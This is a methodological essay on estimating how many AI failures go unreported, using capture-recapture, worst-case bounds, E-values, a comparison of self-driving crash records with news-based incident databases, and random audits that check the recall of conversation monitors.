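We have little reason to expect AI failures to fall within any of these ranges. A doctor who suspects a drug reaction has some training and an official place to report it, which most chatbot users lack. Multiplying the AI Incident Database's two entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024 by 17 would give an estimate of 34 harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimate 2.4 million, and even if that is a thousand times too high, the true number would be 2,400, still far above 34.

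Even in drug safety, people may keep using a convenient estimate of the reporting rate despite evidence against using it. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown, yet cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported. For AI, a reporting rate borrowed from elsewhere is most credible when it comes from the same failure mode, a similar product and similar users.

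### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture doesn't require a complete record. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake must contain many fish they haven't caught.

For AI failures, two incident lists can replace the two catches. Suppose list A has 120 incidents, list B has 80, and 16 appear in both.

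1. List A contains 16 of the 80 incidents on list B, or 20%.
2. If being on list B makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on list A, then A also contains about 20% of all failures.
3. Since A has 120 incidents, the total is about 120 ÷ 0.20, or 600.

In general:

**estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both lists**

The two lists contain 184 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another 416.

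This formula is unstable when the overlap is small. With 12 shared incidents instead of 16, the estimate would be 800. The Chapman method, a standard correction for small samples, lowers the estimate from 600 to about 576, with a 95% interval from roughly 360 to 800. That interval accounts for chance but assumes the method's other conditions hold.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied the method at a French hospital, checked six conditions. The cases on both lists must be real and meet the same definition. All cases must have an equal chance of capture, and the population must not change during the study. Both lists must cover the same time and place. The analyst must identify every shared case correctly, and the lists must be independent.

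Matching AI incidents is difficult in practice because two databases may describe the same event under different titles. If an analyst overlooked half of the 16 matches, the estimate would double to 1,200. Treating different events as the same one would make the estimate too low. But independence is the condition that AI databases most clearly violate.

### When the lists share a source

Suppose 3,000 failures happened and newspapers covered 600 of them. Two databases independently collect incidents from the newspapers. One picks up 20% of the covered failures, or 120, and the other picks up 13.3%, or 80. By chance, about 16 appear in both.

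The formula again gives 600, the number of failures that newspapers covered. The other 2,400 had no chance of entering either database, so they don't affect the overlap. Larger databases would make the estimate of 600 more precise but would still miss the other 2,400.

Databases that draw on the same news are also likely to include the same prominent stories. In the next invented example, newspapers covered all 1,000 failures, but both databases are more likely to include the prominent ones.

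| | Prominent failures | Obscure failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| On list B | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| On both lists | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| **Estimate from the formula** | **100** | **900** | **300** |

An analyst who ignored prominence would estimate 300 failures, less than a third of the true number. Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the right answer. But the estimate for obscure failures would depend on just two matches, so one more match would lower it to 600 and one fewer would raise it to 1,800.

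A third problem arises when one list includes incidents copied from another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured". They compare copying to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them in the second catch. Suppose B's compilers copied 8 of the 16 shared incidents from A and would not have found them otherwise. Without those 8, B has 72 incidents and shares 8 with A, so the estimate rises from 600 to 1,080.

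All these problems create positive dependence, which means an incident on one list is more likely to be on the other. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that positive dependence is common in public health and makes the two-list formula underestimate the total.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure dependence with an odds ratio. Here, it is the odds of being on list B for incidents on list A, divided by the odds for incidents that are not on A. An odds ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent. With two lists:

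**missing incidents = odds ratio × (incidents only on A × incidents only on B) ÷ incidents on both**

In the original example, 104 incidents are only on A and 64 are only on B.

| Odds ratio between the lists | Missing incidents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 208 | 392 |
| 1 (independent) | 416 | 600 |
| 2 | 832 | 1,016 |
| 5 | 2,080 | 2,264 |
| 10 | 4,160 | 4,344 |

Every row of the table fits the two lists equally well. An analyst who is confident that the odds ratio lies between 1 and 5 can report a total between 600 and 2,264. But in the example with 3,000 failures, the odds ratio is about 6.8, so that range would be too low.

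Other evidence can show whether a range of estimates is plausible. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) varied the assumed dependence between lists of casualties. Assuming strong dependence raised the estimates considerably, though assuming weak dependence hardly changed them. All the intervals fell within the confidence interval of a separate study from 2000. Few AI failures have a separate study that would allow this check.

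### Using more than two lists

With a third list, an analyst can estimate some of the dependence between lists instead of assuming there is none. The number of cases missing from all the lists remains uncertain, as Jones and colleagues found when they reanalysed English data on people with serious drug problems.

The three lists covered drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation, and contained 192,551 people in total. Courts and police could refer people to treatment, so the lists were clearly dependent. Four models with different forms of dependence fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total were about 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. Under the usual rules for choosing a model, researchers would have selected the one that gave 927,000, which experts considered infeasible. Adding data from prisons made the problem worse, because the best-fitting model then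 gave an estimate of 1.6 million.

Jones and colleagues also simulated a population of 200,000 with referrals between lists. A model that assumed the lists were independent gave an estimate of 154,400, with a 95% interval from 153,700 to 155,100. The interval was narrow because the lists were long, but its upper end was almost 45,000 below the true number.

The closest parallel to AI incident databases may be a database of migrant deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) uses records from the International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project, which had recorded 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, with 25,712 people dead or missing. The paper sorts the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media.

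The lists were dependent, since journalists may repeat a government's press release. The model therefore assumes several hidden types of incident, each with its own chance of appearing on each list. It also lets the number of deaths affect the chance that anyone records an incident. It estimates between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents and between 31,922 and 41,413 deaths.

The project's records therefore cover 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths. The share of deaths is higher because small incidents are the most likely to go unrecorded. An AI database might similarly cover a larger share of the total harm than of the incidents.

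All four lists passed through the same project staff, which limits how the estimate can be interpreted. If the staff learned of a shipwreck from a UN agency, they might not have recorded that a newspaper covered it too. In a simple two-list calculation, each such omission would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. A boat that sank with no survivors or witnesses might have almost no chance of appearing on any list. Zens and Sigman therefore describe their result as the number missing from the project's database, compared with the complete record the project aims for.

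### Can this work for AI incident databases?

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of AI incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came close to assembling the data for one when it combined three databases and removed the duplicates. The estimate would need those duplicates, but the paper reports only the number of incidents it kept from each database.

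Publishing the overlap between the databases would be useful, but any total estimated from it would need careful labelling. The databases share news sources, and one has supplied entries to another, so comparing them would at best estimate how many AI incidents reached the kinds of sources they use. The comparison could measure how thorough their news searches are, but it would provide almost no information about failures that never became public. The same limit applies to the duplicates that Kumar and colleagues merged in their registry.

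A related method needs only one collection in which the same item can turn up repeatedly. Suppose reviewers sample an AI system's logs and find 40 failure modes, 20 of them once and 9 of them twice. If many have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. A formula based on work by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the total:

**minimum total = number found + (found once × (found once − 1)) ÷ (2 × (found twice + 1))**

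Here, the minimum is 40 + (20 × 19) ÷ (2 × 10), or 59, so at least 19 failure modes probably remain undiscovered. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how much its own sampling missed. It cautions that the estimate covers only what the same sampling process could eventually find. If the logs never show whether a user's files survived, reviewing more logs won't reveal failures that destroyed those files.

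Better estimates would require lists of failures that were selected in different ways. Aviation has an advantage because several authorities may investigate the same accident. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset that combines their records, notes that the overlap between them could in principle show what any one source misses, if the authorities recorded the event independently.

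AI may eventually have similar data. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions. A court may hear about a failure before any journalist does, so court records could reveal some of what the news misses. Comparing the sources would require the monitor to record every source that reported each incident, not only the first. Even then, the sources would not be fully independent, because lawsuits attract journalists.

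### Worst-case bounds

If no ratio is credible and no two lists are independent enough, an analyst can fall back on Manski's worst-case bounds. The analyst fills in every missing outcome with the most favourable value, then repeats the calculation with the least favourable one. The true answer must lie between the two results. Wald used similar reasoning to calculate minimum chances of survival for aircraft.

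Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether its coding agent has damaged their files. Of the 600 who answer, 30 say yes. For simplicity, assume they are all correct.

- If none of the 400 silent users had damaged files, the total would be 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.
- If all of them did, the total would be 430 out of 1,000, or 43%.

The share among users who answered, 5%, is correct for all users only if damaged files were equally common among those who didn't answer. The range from 3% to 43% doesn't require that assumption. It is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of users didn't answer, so surveying a million users with the same response rate would leave it just as wide.

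A modest assumption can narrow the range considerably. If the 400 silent users were at most twice as likely as the others to have damaged files, no more than 40 of them did, and the upper limit falls to 7%. Anyone who disagrees can replace "twice" with a different number and recalculate.

In 113 of Kumar and colleagues' AI incident records, for example, it was debatable whether the AI agent itself had taken the action. Under their original labels, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. They then reassigned all the debatable records to make this share as small as possible, which gave 27%, and then as large as possible, which gave 42%.

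That range is narrow enough to be informative because the uncertain records were a minority and the researchers had all of them. It accounts for uncertainty about labelling, but not for events that never entered the registry.

### Comparing two groups with missing outcomes

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds to test whether more automation leads to more harm. They note that the range of possible answers widens as the unreported share grows. They leave the calculation on real incidents to future work, but an invented example shows how demanding it would be.

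| | Highly automated systems | Less automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 100 | 100 |
| Systems with known outcomes | 80 | 80 |
| Known cases of harm | 16 | 8 |
| Share with harm, known outcomes only | 20% | 10% |
| Lowest possible share | 16% | 8% |
| Highest possible share | 36% | 28% |

Judging by the known outcomes, automation doubles the risk. Depending on the missing outcomes, automation could lower the risk by as much as 12 percentage points or raise it by as much as 28. In this example, the bounds show which group is safer only if no more than about 9% of the outcomes in each group are missing. Public incident databases miss far more than that, so worst-case bounds alone will rarely settle a comparison.

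### The E-value

Srivastava and Sah also propose the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an apparent effect. For a risk ratio above 1:

**E-value = risk ratio + √(risk ratio × (risk ratio − 1))**

If highly automated systems appear to cause harm twice as often as others, the risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common among highly automated systems and also made harm 3.4 times as likely. If either number were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

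The hidden factor might be use in a high-stakes industry such as finance. Suppose all the highly automated systems are in such industries, compared with 29% of the others, and harm is 3.4 times as likely there as elsewhere. The highly automated systems would then cause harm twice as often as the others, even if automation itself made no difference.

A large E-value can make a result look more robust than it is, because the formula assumes that the recorded risks are correct, and reporting bias can easily distort them. If people are twice as likely to report harm by a highly automated system as harm by a less automated one, the recorded risk ratio will be 2 even when the true ratio is 1. A twofold difference in reporting is therefore enough to produce this result, although its E-value is 3.4. Larger differences have been found, such as a nearly sixfold difference in the share of anaphylaxis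 cases reported after two kinds of influenza vaccine.

Analysts should therefore calculate an E-value only after dealing with differences in reporting. They also need exposure data, which Srivastava and Sah list as a requirement.

### When a bound is too wide to use

Whether a bound is too wide depends on the decision it informs. Before Dyson made his estimate from damaged bombers, he tried to calculate the collision rate from theory. He multiplied the density of bombers in the stream by their relative speed and by the area within which two of them would collide. His figure for density alone was uncertain by a factor of 10, so the formula was almost worthless for predicting the rate.

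Dyson could still calculate an upper limit by setting all three quantities to their maximum. Collisions would then destroy only 1% of the bombers on each operation, compared with total losses of about 5%. He could conclude that collisions were not the main danger without knowing whether the true rate was 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%.

Mengesha and colleagues set a factor-of-100 limit for expert ranges. This is a sensible precaution for judging trends, but a fixed limit on width can mislead when there is a specific decision to make. Suppose a company would add a confirmation step to its coding agent if the agent wrongly deleted files more than 1,000 times a year. A range of 1 to 500 deletions spans a factor of 500, but the company could still decide against the step because the whole range is below 1,000. It couldn't decide from a range of 800 to 1,200, which is much narrower but includes values on both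 sides of the threshold.

Unreported failures can be easier to account for if the company works backwards from its decision. If it received 20 reports in the year, the total would exceed 1,000 only if users reported fewer than 2% of deletions, so the company only needs to know whether the reporting rate is above or below 2%. If its evidence can't settle that, the bound is too wide, and more user reports won't help. A random audit might, because it would also find deletions that nobody reported.

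## Self-driving cars: a test against mandatory crash reports

For most kinds of AI failure, there is no fuller record to compare with the incident databases. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because American regulators require companies to report crashes whether or not journalists hear of them, and some fleets' mileage is public. Analysts can therefore check how closely the news-based record matches the mandatory one. However, the mandatory reports are also selective, in ways that can make driverless cars look much worse than human drivers.

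### What companies must report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay attentive. For both kinds, the requirement covers crashes in which the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

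Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any damaging contact involving an automated driving system. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the reporting threshold.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
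| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the middle of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the middle of the next month | No report |

The deadlines start when the company receives notice, which can come from a news story or an unverified complaint. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

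The new threshold makes earlier and later crash counts incomparable and changes the mix of reported crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 736 crashes reported under the old rules between July 2021 and December 2024. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 of them, or 9%. In 528 of the others, the researchers judged that an ordinary driver would not have reported the crash to the police. If the new rule had removed all 528, the automated vehicle would have been the striking vehicle in about a third of the remaining crashes, with no change in how the cars drove.

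Mandatory reports can also contain duplicates. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records, which described only 977 separate incidents. General Motors and Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, both filed reports on each Cruise incident. The 2025 order usually requires only one company to report.

Since 2014, California has separately required companies testing self-driving cars there to report collisions that cause any damage or injury. It also required them to give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) their annual mileage. Under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), collision reports have followed NHTSA's order since April 2026. Companies must now report mileage monthly for test fleets and quarterly for commercial ones. They must also report when a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised.

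The older California rules also required companies to report how many disengagements they had, meaning times when the automation stopped driving during a test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using these counts to rank companies, because they depend on where and how each company tested. It also notes that the reports left out tests on private roads and in other states.

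NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, so its crash reports alone cannot give a crash rate. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues knew of only one company, their employer Waymo, that had voluntarily published both crashes and mileage in enough detail for researchers.

### News reports against mandatory reports

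Abraham and colleagues used California's collision reports to test how much the AI Incident Database reveals about self-driving cars. They took 75 incidents from the database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025. For comparison, *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 970 California collision reports from October 2014 to March 2026.

A small sample could still be useful if it rose and fell with the full record. But from January 2019, when the comparison begins, the correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 means they moved in perfect step and 0 means they had no linear relationship. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

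Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic and Mitigated", according to the level and recent trend of the count. They did this separately for the database and the DMV reports, and the two phases matched in 15.3% of months.

Some agreement would happen by luck. If one source put 20% of months in a phase and the other put 30% there, they would agree on that phase in about 6% of months even if they were unrelated. Adding up such figures for all the phases gives an expected agreement of 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

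**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

Part of this poor result comes from the way the phases work. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts, so those months fell into "No Evidenced Occurrence". The DMV had at least one collision every month, so it could never agree. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That is somewhat better than a kappa of 0.062 suggests, but the database still gave the wrong phase two-thirds of the time. (The paper's stated dates span only 74 months, an inconsistency it doesn't explain.)

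Some of the disagreement between the two sources also comes from a difference in scope. The 75 incidents include Teslas under human supervision and some cars outside California, which the DMV reports do not cover. An analyst could remove this part of the disagreement by filtering the database first.

Next, Abraham and colleagues ran an algorithm that looks for abrupt, lasting changes in a series. They also read the incident reports, using their knowledge of the industry to look for changes in where companies were operating.

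| Change in the DMV reports | Nearest change the algorithm found in the database | Nearest event the researchers identified by reading |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | None | None |
| February 2021 | February 2021 | None |
| December 2021 | October 2022 | June 2022: a Cruise crash, taken as a sign of its expansion |
| August 2023 | None | October 2023: a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise withdrew |
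| November 2024 | November 2024 | None |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert readers find boundaries that statistical methods miss. The best example is Cruise's withdrawal. The algorithm did not detect it in the database, but the readers placed it within two months of the change in the DMV series. For the December 2021 change, the readers' date was only four months closer than the algorithm's.

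This is weak evidence for expert judgement in general. The readers were the researchers who had designed the comparison, not an independent panel who had never seen the DMV data. They also assumed that each company's cars would rarely become more dangerous, so crash counts would change mostly because the amount of driving changed. They could therefore infer when fleets grew or shrank, but not whether the cars became safer.

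That requires mileage data. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of database incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles fell. Safer cars would produce such a fall, but with so few incidents it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). It could also have happened because the press lost interest in minor crashes.

The comparison for self-driving cars shows that a news-based database may not follow the mandatory record, even for a heavily covered technology, but it can't provide a kappa for chatbots or coding agents. Failures of chatbots and coding agents are usually harder to notice than a car crash, which might make the databases less reliable, but some kinds have many more recorded incidents, which would reduce the effect of chance. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents and found a lasting rise from March 2022, which remained when they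 changed their model's settings in many ways. Without a mandatory record of deepfakes, nobody can tell how much of that rise came from changes in reporting.

Mandatory crash reports have gaps too, because some failures don't involve a crash. The AI Incident Database has an entry on 13 Waymo robotaxis that reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. NHTSA's order does not require a report for entering such a zone by itself.

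### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Data on human crashes come mostly from the police, and drivers often settle minor scrapes without calling them. A driverless car's sensors record such scrapes, and the company may have to report them. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated collection of its crash data, cites NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police.

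Teoh and colleagues, supported by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with this by reading the narrative in each crash report. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known name. This question accounts for both the legal threshold and drivers' habit of ignoring it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and they discussed the remaining cases.

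Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the study period. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible crashes in the federal data | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a reasonable person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
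| Only those a reasonable person would have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row compares nearly every contact involving a Waymo with only those human drivers' crashes that were reported to police. Teoh and colleagues use the second row as their main result. Its 95% confidence interval is 60% to 75% lower.

The classification is subjective, so the researchers compared it with signs of police involvement in the federal data. These signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They took this as a hint that they had counted too many crashes as reportable. But the 16% applies to a much larger group. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymos, police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, more than the 64 the researchers counted. Using 83 would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%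 lower.

Waymo would match human drivers only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable. The researchers would have to have missed more than two-thirds of those 203, so a few difficult judgements could not change the direction of the result.

### Adjusting the human crash rate

Another approach is to estimate how many human crashes are missing and add them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, calculated human crash rates for this purpose from police reports and mileage. The correction is:

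**corrected crash rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share of crashes not reported)**

If drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, the actual rate is the police-reported rate divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. Waymo applies this correction only to its measure of crashes with any injury. The figures below cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Corrected for under-reporting? |
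|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Yes |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | No |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo or equivalent human-driven vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | No |

Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between cities, so the national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported could be wrong for the places where it operates. If drivers reported every injury crash, the human rate in the first row would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. If they failed to report half, the reduction would be 87%.

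Airbag deployments are a useful check because they usually follow a substantial impact, which is harder for human drivers to ignore, and because a car can record them automatically. Without any correction, the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction as the injury figures. If police records still miss some human crashes with airbag deployments, the true reduction is larger.

Severe crashes are less likely to be under-reported, but they are also rarer. At the published rates, Waymo had about 180 crashes with an injury, 80 with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and three with a serious injury or death. Using only severe crashes therefore reduces bias from under-reporting but increases random variation.

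The measured reduction in crashes depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later study of 56.7 million miles compared 11 types of crash and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars, which often have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are also reported selectively, since two drivers may settle minor damage privately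 while someone hit by a robotaxi claims against its owner, which would tend to make Waymo look worse.

Researchers can also record human driving directly. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Flannagan and colleagues that built a crash benchmark from data on human ride-hail drivers. Such data can include unreported crashes, but they cover fewer places and shorter periods than police records.

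Even after correcting for under-reporting, crash rates are comparable only if they use the same units. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each Waymo involved in a crash, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would almost double Waymo's apparent risk relative to human drivers.

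Expected crash rates also depend on where cars drive. Scanlon and colleagues' paper on scientific consensus describes a robotaxi service in San Francisco that began in relatively safe areas. After its commercial launch, the service drove more in dense areas, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county average. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues instead used whole urban areas, which makes their benchmark simpler but less precise.

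### Objections to Waymo's studies

Waymo has an interest in showing that its cars are safe, and its employees wrote many of the studies. The company responds that its crash counts come from federal reports, that other researchers can download the data, and that journals have peer-reviewed its methods. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out shared standards for these comparisons, with contributors from Waymo, the insurance institute and other organisations.

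The similar result from Teoh and colleagues is more persuasive, because they decided for themselves which crashes to count. But they too relied on Waymo for the mileage. The difference they found would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than threefold. California's new mileage reports could provide another check, although Waymo supplies those as well.

The crash reports also depend on companies' honesty. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 after the company failed to fully report the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Large fines and sensor records make it riskier to hide a serious crash, but they don't rule it out. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep a crash narrative confidential. Teoh and colleagues found some narratives completely redacted, which makes it harder for outside researchers to classify the crashes.

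Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, which gives them an advantage in the injury figures because there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted as reportable, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had occupants. Waymo replies that its injury measure includes people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures therefore answer this objection better than the injury figures do.

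Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This limits the conclusion to similar roads, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the human benchmarks cover the same cities and exclude freeways. The results also don't apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had not published suitable mileage data.

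Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough to measure their effect on deaths precisely. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even halving that rate would be hard to distinguish from chance. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury measure and says it will report them separately when it has driven far enough.

Some critics would prefer to compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers, since the human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo defends the average as the right benchmark for whether the cars improve on current driving, as do Teoh and colleagues. Comparing the cars with careful drivers would answer a different question, and nobody has reliable figures for how many miles such people drive.

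### Why makers of driver-assistance systems can't be ranked

Comparisons between makers of Level 2 systems can also mislead because some makers learn about many more of their crashes than others. Most of these cars belong to private owners. Some cars may automatically send the maker a record of an airbag deployment and whether driver assistance was on. If a car sends nothing, the maker finds out only if the owner complains and mentions the system. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker may report more crashes just because its cars transmit better data.

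Suppose one maker learns of 90% of its reportable crashes and another learns of only 20%. Even if the second maker's cars crashed twice as often over the same mileage, it would file fewer than half as many reports. To correct the ranking, an analyst would need to know both the mileage and the share of crashes each maker detects. Comparing only crashes with airbag deployments works fairly well for Waymo, but it would not be enough here because the second maker might never hear that an airbag had deployed.

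The rules also give makers little reason to find out more about crashes. NHTSA requires companies to report new information they receive, but not to seek further details. A maker that installs better recording equipment can therefore look more dangerous than one that collects less data.

Even a manufacturer with good data can publish a misleading comparison. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* re-examined a manufacturer's claim that vehicles using a higher level of automation crashed 43% less often than those using a lower level. Adjusting for each group's share of freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%. The manufacturer also did not make clear its threshold for counting a crash, so a direct comparison with ordinary drivers was impossible.

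## Checking automated monitors and user feedback with random audits

For chatbots and coding agents, no regulator collects a fuller record than the company's own. So a company that wants to know what its monitors and users miss has to examine cases that nobody flagged or complained about. The British government did a check like this in 1941, when it had little evidence except bomber crews' reports of where their bombs had fallen.

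Dyson recalls that the crews often reported destroying targets when photographs showed they had missed by several miles. According to the Air Ministry history, reconnaissance photographs also showed oil plants still working after Bomber Command claimed to have disabled them.

By 1941 some bombers carried cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had David Bensusan-Butt of the War Cabinet secretariat compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. The photographs came from more than 500 sorties, flown between 2 June and 25 July according to Wakelam (2011) in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*. The Butt Report counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target.

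| Aircraft recorded as having attacked their target | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Attacking French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Attacking the Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Under a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| With no moon | 1 in 15 |

This was a generous standard, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles. A third of the aircraft sent out didn't claim to have attacked, so only about 22% of all the aircraft came within five miles. The Air Ministry's figure of about a quarter is closer to this share than to the share among aircraft that claimed to have attacked.

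Senior officers objected to the sample. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby of Bomber Command pointed out that the weather had been unusually bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of sorties. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, which would have made bombing look worse in the report than it was. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over the Command in 1942, later believed that the cameras went to the best crews, which would have made bombing look better than it was. Assigning the cameras at random would have prevented this argument.

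Even so, the bias would have had to be very large for the crews' claims to be credible. If crews with cameras made up a tenth of the total and came within five miles a third of the time, the other crews would have had to do so about 70% of the time, more than twice as often, for the overall rate to reach two-thirds. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, thought the figures might be wrong but agreed that navigation was perhaps the greatest operational problem facing the force.

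Bomber Command's research section later used photographs routinely. It compared the seven months before the introduction of Gee, a radio navigation aid, with the five months after. The share of aircraft that reached the target area rose from 33% to 44% for German coastal towns, and from 23% to 29% for inland targets outside the Ruhr. According to Wakelam, Basil Dickins, who led the section, still warned that such a sample could be too small or biased.

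### Why reviewing flagged cases is not enough

AI companies often use a monitor to flag suspicious conversations, then have people or a stronger model review them. These reviews show the monitor's precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real failures) but not its recall (the share of all real failures that it flags), because nobody reviews the conversations it didn't flag. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive for a disease get the definitive test, so doctors never learn how many sick patients the first test missed.

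Suppose a monitor scans 1,000,000 conversations and flags 2,000. Reviewers read all 2,000 and confirm 1,200 failures, so the precision is 60%. From these numbers alone, the recall could be anywhere from close to zero to 100%. A random audit of the unflagged conversations narrows that range.

1. The monitor left 998,000 conversations unflagged. The company draws 5,000 of them by chance.
2. Reviewers find 3 failures among the 5,000, a rate of 0.06%.
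3. Applied to all 998,000 unflagged conversations, this rate implies about 600 missed failures.
4. The total is then about 1,800, of which the monitor flagged 1,200, so its recall is about 67%.

Three failures is a small count, and another random sample of the same size could easily have contained one or six. The 95% range for the number of missed failures is about 120 to 1,750, which puts recall between 41% and 91%. A larger audit would narrow this range.

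| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Failures found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 67% | 41% to 91% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 67% | 53% to 80% |
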